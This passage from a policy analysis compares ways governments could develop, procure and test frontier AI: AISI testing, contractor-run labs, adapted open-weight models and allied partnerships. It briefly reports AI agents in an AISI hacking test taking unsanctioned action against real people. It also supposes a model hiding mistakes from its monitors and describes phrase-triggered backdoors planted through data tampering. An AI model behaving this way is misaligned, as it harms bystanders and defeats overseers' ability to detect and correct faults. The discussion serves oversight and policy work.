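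AISI avoids some conflict by leaving policy to others. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* stresses that the institute's trends report isn't meant to make policy recommendations. A harder test would come if AISI found a dangerous fault in a system that a British department had just bought.

### Access that companies can withdraw

The AI Security Institute (AISI) needed OpenAI's agreement to attack Zero Energy with an unreleased model that had its safeguards turned off. The published results cover only OpenAI's models, though AISI says in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that it expects to test other companies' models in future.

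Voluntary testing can mislead the public. If three developers let AISI test their models and two refuse, the headlines will be about faults in the three. The other two may look safer, even though developers that expect bad results have the most reason to refuse.

AISI also needs companies to trust it with secrets. For example, it tests Google DeepMind's models and has a research agreement with the company. Such agreements give its researchers knowledge they couldn't get otherwise, but AISI could lose them if it publishes a harsh report. Several of its leaders have also worked for the same companies. Even so, AISI seems to have become more outspoken. Its first published tests, in 2024, didn't name the models, whereas the Zero Energy report names all three.

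AISI doesn't need permission to test an open-weight model. It found that two recent Chinese ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Testing open models therefore gives AISI a fairly recent picture of what attackers can do, but can't show what the newest closed models will do when they come out.

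A law could make access depend less on companies' goodwill. Frazier and Rozenshtein propose that the US government use its existing powers under the Defense Production Act to survey AI companies every quarter about their most capable models, including those they use only internally. Testers would at least learn from the survey which models to ask for, though a company could answer every question and still refuse to let them run the models.

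### If AISI had to judge its own models

AISI has already had to judge its own conduct once. In 2026 it gave AI agents internet access during a hacking test, so they would have the same tools as a real attacker. In a small number of runs, the agents took sustained action against real people. Muncaster (2026) reported in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* that the models came from Anthropic and OpenAI.

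The AI Security Institute published an account of the incident in August and paused its riskiest cyber tests. It then restricted internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them. By 1 October it had resumed most of its testing, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

AISI deserves credit for this response. But it set the conditions for restarting and then decided that it had met them, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre. No outside body had to agree. AISI also had fairly little reason to restart early, since it lost only some time and a few test results by pausing.

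The pressure would be much greater if AISI built frontier models. Suppose it had spent £2 billion on a model that a minister had promised to launch before an election, and its testers then found that the model sometimes hid mistakes from its monitors. Fixing the fault would take three months, and the director responsible for the launch would also have to decide how serious it was. AISI would probably also lose access to private models, because OpenAI would be reluctant to show an unreleased model to a competitor.

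For two decades, the US Atomic Energy Commission both encouraged private nuclear power and regulated its safety, as a 1954 law required. In 1957 the commission published an estimate that the worst reactor accident might kill 3,400 people. When researchers updated the study in 1964 and 1965 for larger reactors, they estimated as many as 45,000 deaths. The commission didn't release that work until 1973, under public pressure. Hearings in 1972 revealed that some of the commission's own experts doubted whether reactors' emergency cooling systems would work. Alvin Weinberg, who ran Oak Ridge National Laboratory, lost his job in 1973, by his own account partly because he had pressed the commission about reactor safety.

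The commission's weapons plants are a closer parallel to a government AI laboratory, because the commission owned them and no outside regulator licensed them. In December 1949 the Hanford plant deliberately released radioactive iodine into the air in a secret experiment on detecting Soviet plutonium production. People living nearby didn't learn of it until 1986.

In 1974 Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission. It gave regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research and promotion to a separate agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor, a presidential inquiry found that some of the old promotional attitude still influenced the new regulator, which had inherited many of the old commission's staff. A government that built frontier AI would therefore need to do more than house its testers separately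 from its developers. It would also need to give the testers their own budget, legal protection, and a head who didn't answer to the minister in charge of the laboratory.

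## Can a government combine the two?

A government can avoid judging its own models by leaving most of the development to others. It could do only the testing itself, pay an outside body to run a laboratory, adapt a model someone else has trained, or share a large project with companies and allies, though all four options leave it dependent on others.

### A public team that can reject what it buys

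A government acting as an informed buyer leaves the model and the staff who build it with the developer. It employs a smaller team that writes the requirements, tests the candidate models and can reject all of them. It also keeps several suppliers, because a threat to reject a model means little without a replacement.

American agencies are a long way from this, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). GAO, the audit office of Congress, studied 13 purchases in depth and interviewed officials at five agencies. All five had trouble getting access to experts such as data scientists. Officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs, who wanted software to help decide benefit claims, struggled to work out how to judge the bids. Another agency acquired a chatbot it hadn't asked for, because the vendor had added one to its building-maintenance software.

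Some of the mistakes were basic. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) couldn't share an AI system's maps of disaster damage with its state partners because it hadn't obtained the data rights to do so when it signed the contract. For another purchase, FEMA was short of time and used an existing contract that didn't let it require testing after the award. A specialist could probably have spotted both problems before anyone signed. But officials at Veterans Affairs said that an ordinary contract can take two years to award, so agencies have a strong reason to use existing ones. An informed buyer therefore needs good standard terms ready in advance.

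The Open Contracting Partnership (2026), which advises governments on purchasing, recommends a short first contract that is renewed if the system performs well, open technical interfaces, government ownership of all data and custom code, and a right to leave on 60 to 90 days' notice. The notice period helps less than it seems to, since the Pentagon needed more than six months to move most of its classified work off Claude. To be able to leave, a buyer has to keep a second model running on some of its real work.

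The team itself would be fairly cheap. The Institute for Progress's $84 million plan for CAISI would pay for central testing. Adding five specialists to each of the 24 largest federal departments and agencies would cost another $30 million, assuming $250,000 per specialist. The total, about $115 million, is 7% of the $1.7 billion that GAO says Congress recently appropriated for AI across the government.

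A well-staffed team could still fail if ministers overruled it or if the number of suppliers shrank. Toh and Mullins point out that when American defence firms merged after the Cold War, costs did not fall as advocates of outsourcing had expected. Each new team also risks repeating FEMA's mistakes, because four of the agencies GAO examined were not systematically recording lessons from their AI purchases.

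### A laboratory that a contractor runs

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a new federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) at the Commerce Department. It would measure what AI models can do, develop international standards, look for security weaknesses and advise on export controls. It might train small models for experiments but would mostly study models that companies have already built.

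The laboratory's staff would work for a university or a non-profit, so federal pay scales and hiring rules wouldn't apply to them. The Federation says that AI companies often pay new PhD graduates twice the normal federal maximum, and senior researchers at least five times as much. The operator could offer salaries closer to what these companies pay and charge them to the government as a cost of the contract. Federal law still caps the pay an agency will reimburse for each contractor employee, at $646,000 in 2024, though agencies can make exceptions for some scientists and engineers.

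Money would probably be a tighter limit than the law. The Federation describes a prototype, with dozens of staff and a budget of a few tens of millions of dollars a year, and a full laboratory. Its example for the full laboratory is the Software Engineering Institute, an FFRDC with about 700 staff and a yearly budget of $130 million, or about $186,000 per person for everything, including offices and computers. If the AI laboratory had the same budget and its researchers cost $500,000 each, 100 of them would use $50 million of it. The laboratory could compete for some excellent people, but it would have to be much smaller than the Software Engineering Institute.

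The proposal also offers researchers the freedom to publish, which could attract people who care about publishing but don't want to join the civil service. The Federation says many leading industry researchers have been looking for university jobs, at far lower salaries, to get more freedom in their work.

Recent FFRDCs took about 18 months to set up after the first announcement. The rules require the sponsoring agency to have enough expertise to judge the laboratory's work. The Federation expects CAISI to provide that expertise, but Commerce would have to strengthen CAISI before it could properly supervise a contractor.

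Long-term operators weaken competition. The agreement between an agency and its FFRDC can last up to five years, but the agency can renew it without inviting other bids. The University of California managed Los Alamos alone from 1943 until 2006, and when the Department of Energy held a competition, the winning consortium included the university. An operator that knows the staff, the site and the sponsor has a large advantage. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges past concerns that agencies didn't look hard enough at alternatives when they renewed these contracts, and that FFRDCs drifted beyond their original missions.

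A government can replace the operator without losing the laboratory, because most of the staff usually transfer to the new employer. It can't do this with OpenAI. Continuity also lets researchers take on problems that need several years. The main risk to safety work is that an operator hoping to renew its contract won't want to embarrass its sponsor. The sponsor can also interfere too much. The Department of Energy increased oversight of its laboratories after concerns about how it managed them, and this led to complaints about micromanagement.

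A frontier AI developer could operate under the same structure, as the wartime atomic bomb project did. This would ease the pay problem, but the government would still have to find about $30 billion a year. The operating agreement would determine who owned any model the laboratory trained.

### Adapting a model that somebody else has trained

Three large open-weight models came out in the last quarter of 2026. The French company Mistral released Large 4 in late October, the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and Amazon released Ergo on 1 December. A government can copy any of them onto its own machines and have its own staff or a contractor adapt it.

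Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that holding a model's weights gives a government more dependable control than any agreement with a supplier. The developer can't read what users ask a downloaded model or change the model without warning, though the government still depends on the developer for the next model.

The developer usually still owns the model and sets conditions on its use. Amazon lets anyone run, modify and redistribute its Ergo model for free, subject to an acceptable use policy, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). An army that broke the policy could face a legal claim, but Amazon couldn't disable the model. Amazon also sells cloud services to the government, however, and might have other ways to apply pressure.

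Running a single copy of Mistral Large 4 would cost an agency about $280,000 a year. The model has a trillion parameters, which take up about a terabyte at one byte each. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the agency would need at least 13 chips and in practice 16, each costing $2 an hour. The earlier estimate of $80 million was for serving a few hundred thousand officials and employing 100 staff.

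*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the delay from the first day a publicly available closed model matched each open model's score. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out, and 93 days behind by 3 December. Ergo was 177 days behind. The gap grows daily until someone publishes a better open model. The companies may also have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. The delay is longer for hacking. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) compares the best open model on Epoch AI's cyber index with earlier closed models.

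The delay also depends heavily on the task. Amazon (2026) published scores for Ergo alongside those of open and closed rivals.

| Test | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mistral Large 4 | Best closed model shown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Professional tasks (GDPval-AA) | 86.2 | 89.0 | 86.7 | 90.8 |
| Public software tasks (DeepSWE) | 74.2 | 77.9 | 59.1 | 75.2 |
| Amazon's private software tasks | 65.4 | 58.6 | 39.4 | 85.3 |
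| Scientific computing (Terminal-Bench Science) | 21.3 | 35.7 | 3.1 | 70.2 |
| Amazon's very long tasks | 20.5 | 13.1 | 7.5 | 72.6 |

A ministry that drafts letters and summarises documents would lose very little by using an open model, but an agency that wants an AI agent to work alone on a large project would lose most of the ability it was paying for. Grogan's claim that open models have reached frontier performance is true for at most the top two rows.

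Ergo scores higher than Kimi on Amazon's private tests but lower on most public ones, so a buyer would need to test both models on its own files.

A lower price doesn't always make up for more failures. On Amazon's private software tasks, Ergo cost $1.41 per task, about a tenth as much as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85.3% of them. Over 100 tasks, Ergo would save about $1,270 but fail 20 more times. It would be cheaper overall only if each extra failure cost less than about $64 to find and fix, which would pay for about 40 minutes of a well-paid engineer's time.

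The weights reveal little about how a developer made a model. Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026) distinguishes open weights from open source, which also includes the training data and code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of 16 notable open releases came with the full account of training data that the standard definition of open source requires. So an agency can't check whether the data contained its own test questions, stolen documents or a foreign government's version of history. A developer, or somebody who tampered with the data, could also have made a model misbehave only when it reads a particular phrase. Ordinary tests would probably miss this, and nobody can reliably find such a trigger by examining the weights.

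Switzerland's Apertus avoids much of this uncertainty but is a weaker model. An American agency may also find it hard to use Kimi, the most capable of the three on Raschka's measure. Mozilla reports that Washington considered a ban on open models and decided against it, but The Rundown AI notes that restrictions on Chinese AI companies are still possible. Choosing Ergo instead would leave an agency about three months further behind.

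This design gives the agency full responsibility for safety. Its staff can remove a model's refusals without asking anyone, and the original developer won't know. If the agency doesn't test the altered model, probably nobody will.

### Sharing a project with companies and allies

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that the United States, its democratic allies and leading companies train frontier models together. The partners would order the next generation of chips in advance, build a computing cluster in the United States and carry out one pilot training run. If the run went well, they would expand the project, which might eventually absorb the remaining private and national projects.

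Companies would employ most of the technical staff and could profit from the results. American security agencies would guard the site. Participating countries could use the finished model through a central service, or licensed bodies in each country could receive the weights. Belfield expects Washington to make the main decisions after informing or consulting the other countries, because equal votes might cause deadlock or leave the United States outvoted. He doesn't settle who would own the model.

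His comparison is the F-35 fighter, which an American company built with money and parts from allies. Countries that paid more got earlier aircraft and more access to the technology. He cites a cost of about $400 billion, though that covers buying the aircraft as well as developing them. He acknowledges that the programme became notorious for overruns and delays. The programme also shows how weak a junior partner's position can be. The United States expelled Turkey in 2019 for buying Russian air-defence missiles, even though Turkish firms were making parts for the aircraft.

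If the United States paid half of the late-2026 price of about $30 billion a year and ten allies split the rest equally, each ally would pay about $1.5 billion a year, or about 17 times AISI's budget. Washington could still withhold the model from its allies, and if an ally chose to leave, the chips would remain in America.

Belfield ranks the partnership against a private project and a national one on seven qualities. He puts it first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding a race with rivals and resistance to misuse. He puts it second for security, behind a national project, and last for feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements, offered as a contribution to a debate. He argues that the partnership would be safer because several governments would have to see the evidence before a risky training run, and because a comfortable lead over China would leave time for testing.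 But several governments can also agree to cut corners, particularly if they think the lead is shrinking.

Belfield thinks strict protection against foreign spies would hurt hiring and slow research, even though the companies would still set the pay. He expects it to mean intrusive vetting, limits on foreign travel and windowless offices without personal phones.

Another danger, Belfield suggests, is that if the partnership succeeded, chip makers might eventually sell their best chips only to it, which would give it the same monopoly as a state-run project with no rivals.

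Allies could also try a joint project without the United States. Belfield mentions reports that the European Commission was considering €100 billion for AI research over five to seven years, or €14 billion to €20 billion a year. He thinks such a project would be second-best, because several likely members depend on American military protection. A cheaper version would aim to stay some months behind the frontier. Franzen (2026) reports in *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* that Mistral trained Large 4 in about two months on 4,000 Nvidia chips in its own European data centres. That is nearly six million chip-hours, or $23 million at an assumed $4 an hour, excluding the much larger cost of research. Europe can train a useful model, but Amazon's tests suggest that Large 4 is well behind Kimi.

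### Terms that could protect safety work

Most protective terms in government AI contracts protect the government from the supplier, and fewer protect safety work from the government, which may want weaker limits or a quicker launch. Four kinds of term could help protect that work.

A contract could fix safety funding in advance. For example, the government could set aside 5% of each payment ($10 million on a $200 million agreement) for testing and research on control, and neither side could move it to other work. No published frontier AI contract seems to do this. The rules for FFRDCs come closer, because they require a sponsor to keep its support reasonably steady, though Congress can still cut the money. Britain went further by barring ministers from dissolving its research agency ARIA for its first ten years, but the law doesn't protect ARIA's budget.

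Researchers could have a right to publish their results unless the government gives a specific security reason in writing within, say, 90 days. AISI publishes unwelcome findings about companies' models, but only as a matter of practice, so a minister could stop it. The National AI Laboratory proposal includes freedom to publish, but the laboratory does not exist, so nobody knows whether its sponsor would respect that freedom if a result were embarrassing.

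Independent testing has made the most progress. The General Services Administration adopted an AI clause in autumn 2026, after two rounds of public comment, and it took full effect on 19 October. The government may run automated tests of a language model for safety, truthfulness and bias, and may stop using the model at any time. The supplier must give notice within seven days of any change that materially weakens its safeguards, according to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. An early draft required models to be available for "any lawful" government use, but Will does not mention this requirement, so it is unclear whether it survived.

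The clause would have given FEMA the right to test models, which it lacked. But it doesn't require anyone to run the tests or publish the results, and it wouldn't stop an agency from asking for a model that refuses fewer requests. For now it is only agency policy, which the General Services Administration could withdraw without asking Congress. Contractors have to apply its foreign-control rules to open-weight models, but not to fully open ones, whose makers also publish their data and code. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that had complained about how an earlier draft treated open-source AI, as Will reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026).

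Agencies have tried outside testers too. The Army's Project Linchpin has a separate contract for testing and evaluation, according to GAO. In October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, a test it developed with CAISI to help agencies judge the chemical risks of AI models (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). Meta bought almost half of Scale in 2025, so Scale isn't fully independent of the companies whose models such a test would cover. Mistral planned about three weeks of testing by developers, security experts and government authorities before it published Large 4's weights. The NSA's deputy director didn't say which companies were taking part in the American voluntary testing programme, DiMolfetta reported, so the public can't tell which models have skipped it.

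The right to test should continue after delivery, because developers keep updating their models. The Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (2026), by a lawyer at a defence technology company, recommends contracts that bind a supplier to repeated legal reviews and to any changes those reviews require. It also recommends that governments exclude any product that fails to meet verifiable legal criteria, and give bidders extra credit for qualities such as ease of auditing. A company that spends on safety would then have a better chance of winning. This works only if the government wants those qualities, since the same method could give extra credit to models with fewer limits.

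The author accepts that contracts can't replace durable rules in legislation, which would also bind a government laboratory. Congress has hardly tried to write such rules for AI into law. The defence authorisation law for 2025 includes a statement of policy on keeping humans in control of nuclear-weapons decisions, but the statement carries no penalty. The broader limits on military AI that Congress debated in 2026 were still in pending bills that autumn.

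### Six arrangements compared

The yearly costs below pay for very different things, since only full in-house development and the allied partnership would produce a new frontier model.

| Arrangement | Cost | Recruitment | Speed | Accountability | Safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full in-house development | About $30 billion | Very hard; needs scarce specialists on public pay | About two years to a first model, then hard to keep up | Clear; auditors can see the records | Depends on ministers; testers may answer to the same minister as developers |
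| Plain contracting | Licence fees | Easy; the developer hires | Fast, if officials approve new models quickly | Weak; secret terms and limited audits | Depends on the developer refusing its customer |
| Informed buyer | Licence fees plus about $115 million | Feasible; AISI has hired more than 100 technical staff | Nearly as fast as contracting | Better, if the team publishes its tests | Finds more faults, but the buyer can still ask for weaker limits |
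| Contractor-run testing laboratory | Up to about $130 million | Easier than in the civil service | About 18 months to set up | Fairly clear, but renewals can lack competition | Some distance from ministers; the operator wants its contract renewed |
| Adapted open-weight model | About $80 million | About 100 staff, not necessarily frontier researchers | Quick to start; three to six months behind, more on some tasks | Clear for use, but nobody can inspect the original training | Rests entirely with the agency |
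| Allied partnership | A share of $30 billion or more | Companies pay well; vetting shrinks the pool | Years of negotiation first | Several parliaments, but Washington decides | More governments can object; outside rivals may disappear |

A rich country could afford the informed buyer, the contractor-run laboratory and the adapted open-weight model together. The three would cost about $325 million a year on top of licence fees, or roughly 1% of the cost of building frontier capacity. But they would compete for the same few people who can test a model and interpret the results, so a government might do better to build one strong team first and let the other bodies borrow its staff.
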